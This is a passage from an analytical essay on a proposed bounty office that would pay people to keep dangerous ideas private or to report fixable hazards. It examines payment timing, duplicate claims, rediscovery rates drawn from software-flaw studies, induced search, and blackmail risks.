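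If finders began to doubt that the office could pay, each would want to collect before the money ran out, as depositors do in a bank run. Under payment on publication, they would collect by publishing dangerous ideas. A cap on payments would limit the debt, but it would again create a date when finders have an incentive to leak. At 8% a year, a $10,000 bounty would reach a $100,000 cap after thirty years, and the finder would gain nothing by waiting longer.

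Payments of, say, $800 a year that stop when the idea becomes public would give even an impatient finder some reason to stay quiet, and the office would never accumulate a debt to the finder. But the office has to know what the idea is to notice that it has become public, so a finder whose entry it had never read could keep collecting for years afterwards. Regular payments are therefore practical only once the finder has handed over the description.

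### A finder with a year to live

The finder in the forum thread registers an idea at 20 and learns at 60 that they have a year to live. No interest rate would then give them a reason to wait another year. A $10,000 bounty growing at 8% would be worth $217,000 by then and $235,000 a year later, but the finder would not live to collect the larger sum. Someone about to lose their home is in much the same position, since a later payment can't solve their problem, however large it is.

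The forty-year delay that one reply in the thread counted as a gain is a gain only if enough finders would otherwise have published, and nobody knows what proportion would have. Suppose that under the bounty every finder leaks at 60. Without it, some would have published at 20, while the conscientious ones would have kept quiet, and someone else would have published their ideas forty years after the leak. The bounty then delays each would-be publisher's idea by forty years but releases each conscientious finder's idea forty years early, so it helps only if would-be publishers are in the majority. If the conscientious finders' ideas would have surfaced only twenty years after the leak, the bounty helps as long as would-be publishers make up more than a third.

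The thread also compared the dying finder to a polluter choosing between money now and a clean world for later generations, and pointed out that a few people who think that way can do severe harm. This seems right, and it is another case of the unilateralist's curse, caused by need for money instead of bad judgement. Among a hundred finders with equally dangerous ideas, the one in the worst financial trouble may do most of the damage.

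The office could let heirs inherit the claim, which would help if the finder cares about them. But the finder would then have to leave the description to someone, so a second person would have the idea. A bank might lend against the claim, though it would presumably want to read the description first. Early payment would avoid both problems.

### Paying people to sit on a warning

The formula works worst when a defence is possible and the office wants the description at once. With a danger of 10,000, a finder who registers a fixable weakness and hands over the description the same day would receive 20 units. A finder who waited ten years would receive 100,020 units, about five thousand times as much. Under the punishing version, the prompt finder would owe the office 80 units.

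No bounty office has tested how people respond to such an incentive. The closest comparison is rewards for reporting fraud, some of which unintentionally grow with delay. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's award rules (SEC 2017), a whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the money that the authorities collect from the offenders. Longer frauds usually lead to larger penalties, so a whistleblower who waits can receive a larger reward.

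*Whistle Blowing* (Depoorter and De Mot, 2004) models this problem for the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private people sue those who defraud the government. It finds that when the reward depends on the amount recovered, whistleblowers don't end the fraud at the best time for society. Competition between whistleblowers only partly solves this, because stigma and the fear of losing job opportunities hold people back. The Act also has a first-to-file rule, which the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* describes as a bar on copycat claims, so anyone who waits risks getting nothing.

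The SEC tries to cancel out the advantage of waiting by reducing the award percentage. *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2020) concerns someone who waited 45 months to report. Meanwhile, the violations continued, the offenders made more money, and the penalties used to calculate the award increased. The whistleblower feared retaliation, but also waited another seven months after leaving the company. The SEC reduced the award and still paid more than $1.7 million. Bad IDEA would have multiplied the danger by 3.75 for the same 45 months.

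The SEC still makes such reductions. *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026) awarded about $1 million to someone who had delayed unreasonably and so lost the usual presumption that smaller awards are set at the maximum 30%. *Whistleblower Receives Award of Approximately $1.5 Million* (2018) describes a reduction for a whistleblower who had delayed reporting and benefited financially during the delay.

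Reducing the percentage may not be enough to discourage waiting, however, because it can't go below 10. Suppose the penalties for a fraud grow by $1 million a year. Someone who reports it after one year and gets 30% receives $300,000. Someone who waits four years and gets only 10% receives $400,000, which is worth about $344,000 after discounting the extra three years at 5%. Waiting therefore pays more, unless somebody else reports first.

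It's less clear that people wait on purpose. Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Reduces Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Award for Unreasonable Delay*, a law firm's note on another award, quotes the SEC's concern that whistleblowers could delay and receive more as wrongful profits build up, but adds that the SEC did not find this in that case. Whistleblowers have many other reasons to hesitate, such as fear for their jobs. The finder of a dangerous idea may have fewer, and would know that waiting increases the payment if the formula openly multiplies it by t.

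### Rewards for prompt disclosure

Curello and Sinander (2021), in *Screening for Breakthroughs*, work out how to reward prompt disclosure. In their model, someone privately learns that a better technology has become available but would prefer to carry on as before. For example, a firm might discover a way to cut its emissions that would raise its costs. A regulator, or whoever else is in charge, can provide benefits before the disclosure and promise a reward for it.

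The person with the news will disclose it promptly only if the reward today is at least as large as the benefits they would receive while waiting plus the discounted value of the later reward. Curello and Sinander prove that these two amounts are equal in the best schemes. In an important special case, the best scheme has a deadline, with generous benefits before it and low benefits afterwards, as with unemployment benefits in Germany and France. The reward for disclosure falls until the deadline.

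For example, suppose the benefits are $10,000 a year for ten years and $2,000 a year after that, and the person discounts at 5%. The reward for disclosing should be worth about $103,000 at the start, $75,000 after five years and $40,000 from the tenth year on. The reward falls with the calendar date because the person in charge can't see when the breakthrough happened. A bounty office can't see when a discovery was made either.

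The model's condition for prompt disclosure also applies to a finder who is deciding when to hand over a warning. If the finder receives nothing while waiting, the reward must not grow faster than the finder's discount rate. The model doesn't fit this case completely, because it deals with useful information and assumes that nobody can use the new technology without the person in charge noticing, whereas the finder of a dangerous idea can publish it anonymously.

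Compound interest keeps a finder silent only if the reward grows faster than the finder discounts future money. No single growth rate works for every idea, because a rate high enough to keep a patient person quiet about an idea with no defence will also make that person hold back a warning that could have led to a defence.

The office therefore needs separate prices for warnings and for ideas without a defence. It could pay a fixed sum for warnings, which gives nobody a reason to wait, whatever their discount rate. Only the payment for ideas without a defence would grow with time. The finder of a fixable weakness might still register it as unfixable to get the growing payment, and the office couldn't tell from the hash. But it could refuse to pay for the delay if somebody developed a defence within, say, a year of publication. Some finders who honestly believed that no defence existed would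 lose that payment, but the risk would give them a reason to think hard about defences before deciding to keep quiet.

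## What should happen to the payment when other people find the same idea?

Bad IDEA divides the main part of the payment by the number of finders, to discourage people from sharing a hazardous idea. This deters a finder from telling an acquaintance who would register the idea and keep the money, but it doesn't deter friends who agree to pool their payments.

Suppose an idea has a danger of 100, a delay of five years and a rediscovery probability of 0.5. A single finder would receive 505 units. Two friends who both register it would receive 255 each, or 510 together. They gain 5 units because each collects the small rediscovery term in full, and ten friends would collect 550 together. The punishing version of the formula discourages this slightly, since two friends would get 490 together where one finder would get 495, but a 1% loss is unlikely to stop anybody.

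One person can also register the same idea under several names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The office would see nothing suspicious in the codes. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that people sometimes create several aliases and submit the same software flaw to a bug bounty repeatedly.

Dividing by n becomes much easier to exploit once an honest stranger has registered the idea too. If the bounty is 500, and ignoring the small rediscovery term, a cheat with one entry gets 250, and so does the stranger. If the cheat adds a second entry, he collects two of the three shares, or 333, and the extra 83 comes out of the stranger's payment.

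Checking everyone's identity would stop aliases, but it would also turn away finders who insist on anonymity. The cheat could still recruit real friends, which is worse than using aliases because each friend is one more person who knows the idea, while an alias only takes money from the office or other finders. An office that checks identities and then splits the bounty evenly would therefore be paying finders to spread the idea it wants to keep private.

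### A rule that removes the gain

The same problem comes up in rewards for reporting piracy. *Argus* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which the owner of a film gives each cinema a copy with its own hidden mark and pays members of the public who report pirated copies. The owner wants to know how widely a copy has leaked. An informer who reported under five names would collect five rewards and make the leak look five times as wide.

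To prevent this, they require that a group's total payment not rise with the number of claims it makes. This must hold for every possible group, including one person using several names, and for any number of outside claimants.

If all claimants get the same amount, the condition leads directly to a rule. Call the payment to each claimant r(n) when there are n claims. Someone who adds a second claim goes from r(n) to 2·r(n + 1). For this not to be a gain, r(n + 1) can be at most half of r(n), so every additional claim has to cut everyone's payment at least in half. The most generous rule that does so, starting from a bounty of c, pays each claimant

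c·2^(−n+1)

Zhang and colleagues credit this halving rule to earlier work on blockchain systems. If the bounty is 500, one finder gets 500, two get 250 each and three get 125 each, for totals of 500, 500 and 375. The table shows what happens when a cheat competes with one honest stranger.

| Entries by the cheat | Even split: cheat | Even split: stranger | Halving: cheat | Halving: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
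| 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 333 | 167 | 250 | 125 |
| 3 | 375 | 125 | 188 | 63 |
| 9 | 450 | 50 | 9 | 1 |

Under the halving rule, the cheat breaks even on the first false entry and loses money on every further one. Even a small registration fee would make the first one a loss too.

The last column shows a new weakness, though. Someone who doesn't care about the money can ruin an honest finder's payment by registering the idea nine times. They would have to know the idea first, but a colleague with a grudge or a friend the finder confided in might. This risk gives finders a better reason to keep the idea to themselves than anything in Bad IDEA's formula.

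Argus uses a more elaborate rule that pays earlier informers more. With a bounty of $1 million and twenty informers, the first would get $100,000, the fifth $6,250, the tenth $196 and the eighteenth $1.07. Zhang and colleagues prove that payments must shrink roughly like this under any rule that meets their condition.

Under their rule, part of each payment depends only on the informer's place in the queue, so the owner can pay it immediately. The owner pays the rest at the end, because it depends on the final number of claims. This split would be useful to a bounty office that makes early payments, which also doesn't know how many other people will later report the same idea.

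### What honest finders lose

The halving rule reduces the payment by the same amount whether ten people found the idea independently or told each other about it. If ten people independently think of the same idea and all keep quiet, each receives about 1 unit from a bounty of 500, and together they receive less than 10. An even split would give each of them 50.

A finder deciding whether to register has to guess how many other finders there are. If other people find the idea independently and their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the expected payment is c·e^(−m/2) under the halving rule and c·(1 − e^(−m))/m under an even split.

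| Average number of other finders | Expected payment, even split | Expected payment, halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 303 |
| 2 | 216 | 184 |
| 5 | 99 | 41 |
| 10 | 50 | 3 |

The protection against cheating barely reduces the offer's value to a finder who expects one or two rivals, but it makes the offer worthless to one who expects ten. Yet the office most needs nearly everyone to accept when many people have the idea.

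The problem is much less serious for warnings. Once one person has told the office about a fixable weakness, a second report adds little beyond confirmation. The office can pay the first reporter in full and later ones nothing, as under the False Claims Act's first-to-file rule. This also meets the condition, because extra claims earn nothing and the honest first reporter keeps the full payment if someone else later reports the same thing.

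Paying only the first finder doesn't work when the goal is silence. The tenth finder can publish as easily as the first, and has no reason not to if they expect no payment. An office buying silence therefore wants to pay everyone who found the idea independently, but it can't do that safely unless it can distinguish them from friends who heard the idea from a finder.

It is hard to see how a bounty program could tell whether two reports were independent, since friends can write their descriptions separately and register months apart. Even for software flaws, which have dated public records, Herr and colleagues say it isn't clear how independent the discoveries are, because researchers follow each other's work and look where someone else has just found something.

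Niplav and the co-author also consider making the total payout grow with the number of independent discoveries, reasoning that an idea several people have found must be easier to find. If the total grew with the square root of the number of finders, for instance, two finders would share 707 units instead of 500. A finder could then gain the pair an extra 207 units by telling one friend, who would pose as an independent finder. Any rule that increases the total payout with the number of independent finders creates the same incentive to fake them.

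### What silence buys when others may find the idea

Besides wanting to be paid, any of the other finders may publish the idea. The first finder's silence then has no further value.

Suppose the finder would otherwise publish today, and that each year other people find and publish the idea at a rate λ. The chance that it is still private after s years is e^(−λs). Adding up these chances over a period of T years gives the average delay that the finder's silence buys:

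(1 − e^(−λT))/λ

If nobody else would ever find the idea, keeping it secret for twenty years delays it by twenty years. The expected delay falls to 12.6 years if the rediscovery rate is 0.05 per year, and to two years if it is 0.5. The table compares these delays with the rediscovery term in Bad IDEA for an idea with a danger of 10,000. In the table, p is the chance that someone else finds the idea within the twenty years.

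| Yearly rate (λ) | Rediscovery probability (p) | Average delay bought | Value, if a year's delay is worth $10,000 | Rediscovery term (p·√d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 18.1 years | $181,000 | 18 units |
| 0.05 | 63% | 12.6 years | $126,000 | 63 units |
| 0.2 | 98% | 4.9 years | $49,000 | 98 units |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 2.0 years | $20,000 | 100 units |

As the value of silence falls to a ninth of what it was, the rediscovery term rises more than fivefold.

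Under payment on publication, the office doesn't need to estimate λ. An idea that others find easily surfaces early, so t is small and the finder gets little. Averaged over many such ideas, the payment for delay is proportional to the delay the office actually bought, provided that the finders would have published and didn't leak. The formula already accounts for the rediscovery probability through t, so adding p separately counts it twice, with the wrong sign.

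With early payment, however, the office has to decide before it can see how long the idea would have lasted. If it assumes λ is 0.05 when the true rate is 0.5, it pays $126,000 for a delay worth $20,000. Niplav and the co-author themselves call p "really hard to estimate".

The calculation also shows why a standing offer could be worth more than a private deal. The delay ends when someone who has found the idea publishes it, and not every finder will. If each finder had a 15.9% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, a discovery rate of 0.5 a year would mean a publication rate of only about 0.08. The first finder's silence would then delay publication by ten years instead of two. Persuading later finders to keep quiet can therefore multiply the value of paying the first one. However, we would expect about ten later finders over the twenty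 years, and under the halving rule each would then be offered about 3 units out of 500.

### Should an easily found idea earn more or less?

Niplav and the co-author wanted to pay more when rediscovery is likely and less for ideas that are very difficult to discover, so that people don't put great effort into researching new hazards.

Suppose one person finds an idea that several laboratories will probably find within two years, and another finds an idea that might have stayed hidden for a century. Once both ideas exist, the second person's silence is worth far more. But if that person went looking only because of the reward, the world would have been safer without the offer, and a high reward for such ideas would lead more people to look for them.

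Both arguments are sound, but one concerns the value of silence after a discovery and the other concerns which discoveries people make in the first place. They barely conflict in Bad IDEA because its rediscovery term is so small. If the office instead multiplied the whole payment by p, the probability of rediscovery, a finder owed 1,000 units for danger and delay would get 950 for an idea with p = 0.95 and 50 for one with p = 0.05. The finder of the rare idea, whose silence matters most, would then have almost no reason to keep quiet. Multiplying by 1 − p would reverse the two payments, so the office would pay the most for the ideas it least wants anyone to find.

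Which error is worse depends on how much searching the reward would induce. But the rediscovery probability is a poor guide to whether a particular finder went looking for a dangerous idea. A chemist working on something harmless can stumble on an idea nobody else would have had. A speculator has reason to prefer obvious ideas, because they take little effort to think of and will probably surface soon, which is when the office pays. A bonus for a high rediscovery probability would encourage people to register hundreds of easy guesses.

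The office would do better to leave p out of the price of silence and deal with hunting through rules about who can claim and for what. For example, it could ask early claimants how they got the idea, although people would lie.

The number of finders, n, creates a second conflict because it is evidence about p. Suppose the office thinks an idea is equally likely to be easy to find (0.5 finders a year) or hard to find (0.05 a year), and that one finder in ten registers. If one other person registers the idea within five years, the chance that it is easy to find rises from 50% to 89%. If nobody does, the chance falls only to 44%, because most finders don't contact the office.

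So a second registration should raise the office's estimate of p, and in Bad IDEA a higher p means higher pay. But the same registration halves the main part of the payment. With a danger of 100 and a delay of five years, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 and n from one to two cuts the finder's payment from 505 units to 259. The finder therefore loses the extra pay for an easy idea once a second registration suggests that the idea was easy.

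A friend's registration would also distort the estimate by making a rare idea look common. If the office pays on publication, it gets this evidence only after the idea is public.

### How often people find the same software flaw

Nobody appears to have measured how often people independently think of the same dangerous idea. The closest measurements are for software flaws. A person who finds one can report it, sell it or keep it for later. Governments that keep flaws for spying want to know how soon somebody else will find them.

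Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The collection covered 2002 to 2016, and all the flaws were "zero-days", which had no publicly available fix. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws other people had since found and made public. The overlap was 0.87% for a typical 90-day period, 5.76% for a typical year, and 40% when they treated all fourteen years as one period.

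They also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than about eighteen months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature of a flaw clearly predicted how long it would last, although the sample may have been too small to show one. If specialists can't tell how long a known flaw in known code will stay secret, an examiner at a bounty office is unlikely to do better with a private idea.

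Herr and colleagues found higher rediscovery rates with a different method. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws reported in four pieces of software, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if more than one party reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
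| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most rediscoveries came quickly. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month and 9.5% within three months. For Android, the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%. About a fifth of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome had at least two duplicate reports, as did about 30% of those in Firefox and Android, and one flaw had eleven.

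Counting duplicates was difficult. In the original July 2017 version of the study, Herr and colleagues gave an overall rate that reached 19.6% for 2016. They later found that some of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automated testing system reporting the same flaw twice, or from one person reporting it more than once. Removing these cases lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points. Google couldn't label every duplicate consistently even with full access to its own records, so an office comparing loosely worded ideas should expect to make more mistakes.

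### Why the estimates differ

The RAND study covers flaws that a private group kept because they were useful for breaking into systems, while *Taking Stock* covers any serious flaw that somebody reported. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who want flaws for private use look for different ones, and use different methods, than people who plan to report them. Automatic testing, for instance, often finds different flaws than a person reading the code would.

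They also count different events. Ablon and Bogart count a flaw only when it becomes public, so their data leave out cases where two spy agencies find the same flaw and both keep it secret. They say that information about what other private groups hold would improve their estimate. Herr and colleagues count any second report to the software's maintainers, whether or not the public ever hears about it.

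Both figures could be too low. *Taking Stock* stops counting when the maintainers publish a fix, because nobody has much reason to report the flaw after that. Criminals who find a flaw don't report it. Records are also incomplete. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before two groups independently found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Aliases that the researchers didn't detect would inflate the rate.

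If exploits expired at a constant rate, the RAND study's average exploit life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% expire each year. That is more than twice the study's yearly overlap of 5.76% and close to the overall rate in *Taking Stock*. Disclosure by an exploit's finder may explain part of the gap, since it ends the exploit's life but isn't a rediscovery. The 5.76% figure probably understates the chance that a secret gets out within a year.

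These rates lead to very different prices for silence. If 5.76% of ideas surfaced every year, twenty years of silence would delay an idea by 11.7 years on average. At 12.7% the average delay would be 6.9 years, and at Android's 21.9% it would be only four. The estimates for the two lower rates assume that the rates in *Taking Stock* continue year after year, which the data can't show, since the records mostly stop within months.

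The RAND rate is the better comparison for ideas that people hold in secret, because it measures how often secrets become public. But an office would get its ideas from outsiders, and in the RAND data the flaws that the private group had bought from third parties lasted only 1.4 years on average. Somebody selling a secret may have found an easy one, or may have offered it to others. At that rate, a finder who stayed silent for twenty years would keep the idea from becoming public for less than a year and a half on average.

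Ideas also differ from flaws in ways that could move the rate in either direction. Thousands of people search the same Chrome code for flaws, many of them for money, while few people deliberately search for most kinds of dangerous idea. But researchers in a field read the same papers and run similar experiments, as Rotblat correctly assumed about uranium in 1939, and nobody can release a patch that makes an idea stop working.

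Some evidence suggests that the worst flaws are harder to rediscover. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, told Herr and colleagues that duplicates made up 16.9% of cases at its highest severity level, and 28.1% and 25.8% at the next two. If dangerous ideas follow the same pattern, silence is most valuable for the ideas with the highest d, and niplav's rediscovery term would be lowest relative to √d for those same ideas.

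All these measurements end by 2017, before AI systems could do much of the searching, so they shouldn't be taken as current rates. People who give the same AI system the same code are likely to get some of the same flaws back. Herr and colleagues already treated it as rediscovery when two parties found a flaw with the same automatic tool, and noted that attackers are more likely to use a widely available tool. The same could happen with ideas if many people put similar questions to the same few systems. Any one person's silence would then keep an idea private for less time. Maintainers might also fix some flaws sooner, because they can run the same search first.

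A high rate of rediscovery weakens the case for secrecy. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a related point about how the American government decides whether to keep a software flaw secret or tell the company that can fix it. If rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely choose to share. A bounty office can use the same reasoning to choose between paying for silence and paying for a warning. It can pay for silence and wait if an idea will probably stay hidden for decades. But if others are likely to find the idea within two years and a defence is possible, the office should pay for the warning now, because the defence has to be built in that time.

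## Would paying for dangerous ideas produce more of them?

A bounty might lead people to look for dangerous ideas they would never otherwise have had. The Cambridge researcher raised this objection to the existential-risk bounty, and another commenter added that people who had worked on ideas for the bounty might later publish them elsewhere. The post's author had counted on such searches, suggesting that private investors could fund an open-ended hunt for new risks and recover their money from the bounty.

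Niplav and a co-author list the same incentive among the drawbacks of their own scheme in *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)*. A bounty can cause induced search, meaning that people hunt for hazardous ideas only because a reward exists, but it also persuades some people not to publish. Whether the bounty is harmful overall depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose people would find N dangerous ideas without a bounty and publish each with probability s. The bounty lowers that probability to s′, but it also leads people to find M extra ideas, each of which leaks with probability q. Fewer dangerous ideas become public if

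N(s − s′) > M·q

If people would find 100 ideas anyway and the bounty lowers the chance of publication from 0.3 to 0.2, it keeps ten more ideas private. If it also produces 50 extra ideas that leak with probability 0.2, ten of those become public, and the office has paid without reducing the number of public ideas. The table shows how many extra ideas would cancel the benefit in other cases, starting from 100 ideas and a publication probability of 0.3.

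| Chance of publication with the bounty (s′) | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |

If the extra ideas leak as often as the others, so that q equals s′, the condition is that the total number of ideas grows by a smaller factor than the chance of publication falls. For example, a bounty that halves the chance of publication does more good than harm as long as it less than doubles the number of ideas.

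The formula treats all ideas as equally harmful, which probably makes the bounty look better than it is. If the office pays more for more dangerous ideas, people hunting for money will look for the worst ones they can think of. If the extra ideas are twice as harmful on average, only 25 of them would cancel out the benefit in the first example.

Nobody knows any of these numbers for dangerous ideas. Niplav and the co-author mention the base rate at which people discover and publish hazards but don't estimate it. The best evidence on how many extra ideas a reward might produce comes from software.

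### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty program, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most important systems (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what followed, using Google's internal data on 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024.

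After the increase, Google received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%, but the total might have risen anyway. The researchers tested for a sudden jump at the date of the change and estimated about 10 extra bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. They concluded that there was no definitive evidence of an effect on the total.

The change was much clearer for valuable bugs. Google received three more Tier 0 bugs a month, and their share of all bugs rose from about 1% to about 7%. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional, or "high merit", rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. There was no significant change in any type of bug in two other Google programs, where rewards stayed the same.

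Wang and colleagues also calculated elasticities, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a bounty office that doubles its rewards when 30% of ideas leak. It shows how low the leak rate would have to fall to keep the number of leaked ideas from rising, assuming that extra ideas leak as often as the rest.

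| Type of bug | Elasticity | 95% interval | Extra finds if rewards double | Leak rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.206 | 0.088 to 0.451 | 21% | 25% |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 | 24% | 24% |
| High merit | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 | 134% | 13% |
| Tier 0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 | 724% | 4% |

The Tier 0 figure is very uncertain because those bugs were so rare before the increase, and Wang and colleagues warn that outside events could have affected all the estimates. The elasticities also can't be used to predict the effect of opening an office, since going from no reward to any reward is an infinite percentage increase. Still, supply seems to have responded most where the stakes and rewards were highest, which for a bounty office would mean more of the most dangerous ideas.

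The extra bugs came from a small group of unusually productive newcomers and from existing participants who turned to more valuable targets. The number of people who joined each month barely changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two types of participant. "Incidental" researchers come across a bug while using Google's products and will report it if the payment covers their trouble, but paying them more than that makes little difference. "Professional" researchers earn a large part of their income from bounties, so they respond to the size of the payment.

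If finders of dangerous ideas divide in the same way, incidental finders mostly account for N and professionals for M. The office would then want to pay just enough for a chemist who stumbled on something harmful to get in touch, because paying more would mainly recruit professional hunters. But reporting a bug takes an incidental finder perhaps a day's work, while keeping an idea private can mean giving up a publication. Enough money to make up for that loss might also be enough to attract professionals.

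### Why extra finds help with software

Google wants induced search. A bug is in the code whether or not anyone looks for it, and once Google has fixed it, an attacker who finds it later can't use it. To include this benefit, let b be the chance that finding an extra idea early prevents harm that it would otherwise have done. The bounty then helps if

N(s − s′) + M·b > M·q

If b is larger than q, extra finds are good however many there are. This condition plausibly holds for software, because a company can often fix a bug before anyone leaks it. If no defence against an idea is possible, b is zero and each extra find only adds risk. The added risk is smaller if others would soon have found the idea anyway, because the search then only makes the discovery happen sooner.

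*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, models how a bounty affects people who might attack a company. The company and several hackers race to find one flaw. Each one's chance of finding it first is their own effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a constant for how hard the flaw is to find. Some hackers would gain so little from misusing the flaw that they search only if there is a reward. Others would attack if there were no reward but prefer to report the flaw and get paid. The rest attack regardless of what the company offers.

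In this model a bounty always makes the company more secure overall, but it can also spur the remaining attackers to try harder. The company searches less itself because it relies on outsiders, so if few outsiders take part, attackers face less competition than before.

Suppose the attackers put in two units of effort, the company also puts in two, and the difficulty constant is four. The attackers have a 25% chance of finding the flaw first. If a bounty brings in outsiders who add four units of effort, the attackers' chance falls to 17%. Even if the company then halves its effort and the attackers increase theirs to 2.5 units, the attackers' chance is 22%, still lower than without the bounty.

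In the model, the company fixes the flaw as soon as anyone reports it, so only the first person to find it can benefit. When an idea has no defence, an attacker who finds it second can use it as well as one who finds it first. Extra searchers then don't reduce the attackers' chances, and every searcher who succeeds is another person who could leak the idea.

One benefit in the model might partly carry over, because a person who would have misused an idea might sell their silence instead if the office offers more than the misuse is worth to them. But the office would still have to trust someone who was willing to do harm and knows how, whereas a company can fix the flaw once it has bought the report.

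An office that pays for warnings can therefore welcome some of the searching its payments encourage, while an office that pays for silence should try to prevent it. This is another reason to price warnings and silence separately.

### Paying factories to destroy a gas

In a well-documented case from climate policy, factories produced a hazard because they were paid to destroy it. The hazard was HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a waste product of making a common refrigerant. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to reduce emissions, factories could earn credits for destroying the gas and sell those credits, sometimes for far more than the destruction cost.

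*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another greenhouse gas, increased their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra gas.

The same calculation could lead someone to produce dangerous ideas. Suppose it takes two weeks of work, worth $4,000, to come up with an idea that has a 30% chance of earning $50,000. The expected reward is $15,000, for an expected profit of $11,000, so a bounty hunter would keep going until the easy ideas ran out.

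Regulators can limit a factory's credits to the amount of waste it produced before the scheme began, but a bounty office has no record of how many dangerous ideas a person used to have. It could limit how many bounties each person can collect in a lifetime, which would discourage professionals without affecting someone who happens on a single idea. As with a cap on entries, the office would have to know who its finders are.

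Dangerous ideas are a harder problem than HFC-23 in one respect, because a factory could destroy the extra gas it made to earn credits, but nobody can destroy an idea once someone has had it.

### Charging people who search

Niplav and the co-author's punishing formula is meant to deter hunters, but the payment is negative only when

t < n(1 − p)/√d

With one finder and a rediscovery probability of 0.2, the penalty lasts only seven hours if the danger is a million, compared with the 29 days calculated earlier for a danger of 100. It lasts longer when more people register the idea, reaching 292 days with ten finders and a danger of 100. However, we can't tell from the number of finders whether any of them went looking for the idea.

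Even during that period, the office would struggle to collect the money. A finder who would owe something can choose not to make a claim, and the office may have only a hash without a name.

A larger charge wouldn't solve the problem. To cancel out the payment for five years of silence, the charge would have to be 63 times as large for a danger of 100 and 625 times as large for a danger of 10,000. It would also cancel out the payment to people who found the idea by accident, because the formula doesn't measure whether a finder searched.

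Another approach is to limit who hears about the offer. Niplav and the co-author suggest "gently sharing" the existence of their scheme with trusted people. Fewer people would then search for dangerous ideas to earn the bounty, but the offer would also reach fewer of those who already have such ideas. The existential-risk post suggests restricting the bounty to people who can show they are conscientious and mentally stable, but leaves open how practical this would be.

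The office could also pay only for ideas that people had before it announced the bounty. A one-off offer like this can't encourage people to look for new ideas unless they expect the office to repeat it. Finders would need proof of the date, such as old laboratory notes or an email, which many of them won't have.

### Threats to publish

The anonymous LessWrong poster wasn't making a threat, but an office with money to spend would eventually meet real blackmailers. Someone who never intended to publish an idea can threaten to do so unless the office pays. If the office thinks publication would do $10 million of harm and that there is a 10% chance the threat is serious, paying up to $1 million looks worthwhile in that one case, but other people may then learn that threats work.

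A published price list doesn't prevent this if the office is willing to make exceptions. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although the highest reward listed in its bug bounty program was $10,000.

Even small exceptions can attract imitators. Sophos' *The unintended consequences of rewarding beg bounty hunters* describes someone who rewarded a trivial, unsolicited bug report as a kindness, and then received five to ten times as many reports of little or no value. This is one anecdote from a security company's blog, and nobody in it threatened to publish anything dangerous, but it fits the worry about precedents.

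Threats raise s′, the chance that people publish ideas they would have found anyway. In the first example, 70 of the 100 finders would have kept quiet without a bounty. If seven of them threaten to publish, the office refuses to pay, and three follow through, the number of ideas the bounty keeps private falls from ten to seven.

The office should therefore fix its prices in advance and refuse to pay anyone who threatens to publish. That policy would be painful to follow, because the office would sometimes refuse a payment that would have kept a dangerous idea private. Paying early doesn't remove the problem either, since a finder who has taken the money can ask for more the next year.

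Payment on publication offers some protection against blackmail. The office hasn't read the idea, and anyone can claim to have a terrible one, so a blackmailer would have to reveal it to be believed. The office can reasonably ignore people who won't, but it will then sometimes ignore a serious threat.

### Paying people who would have kept quiet anyway

The Cambridge researcher also wrote that people at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had occasionally thought of a possible new contributor to existential risk and decided not to publish it. They did this without a bounty, and offering money for such restraint could weaken it, an effect economists call crowding out.

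A person who keeps an idea private because publishing it would be wrong may start to see silence as a service they should be paid for. If the office then rejects their claim, or offers $500, they may feel free to publish. They could also take a low payment as a sign that the experts don't consider the idea very dangerous.

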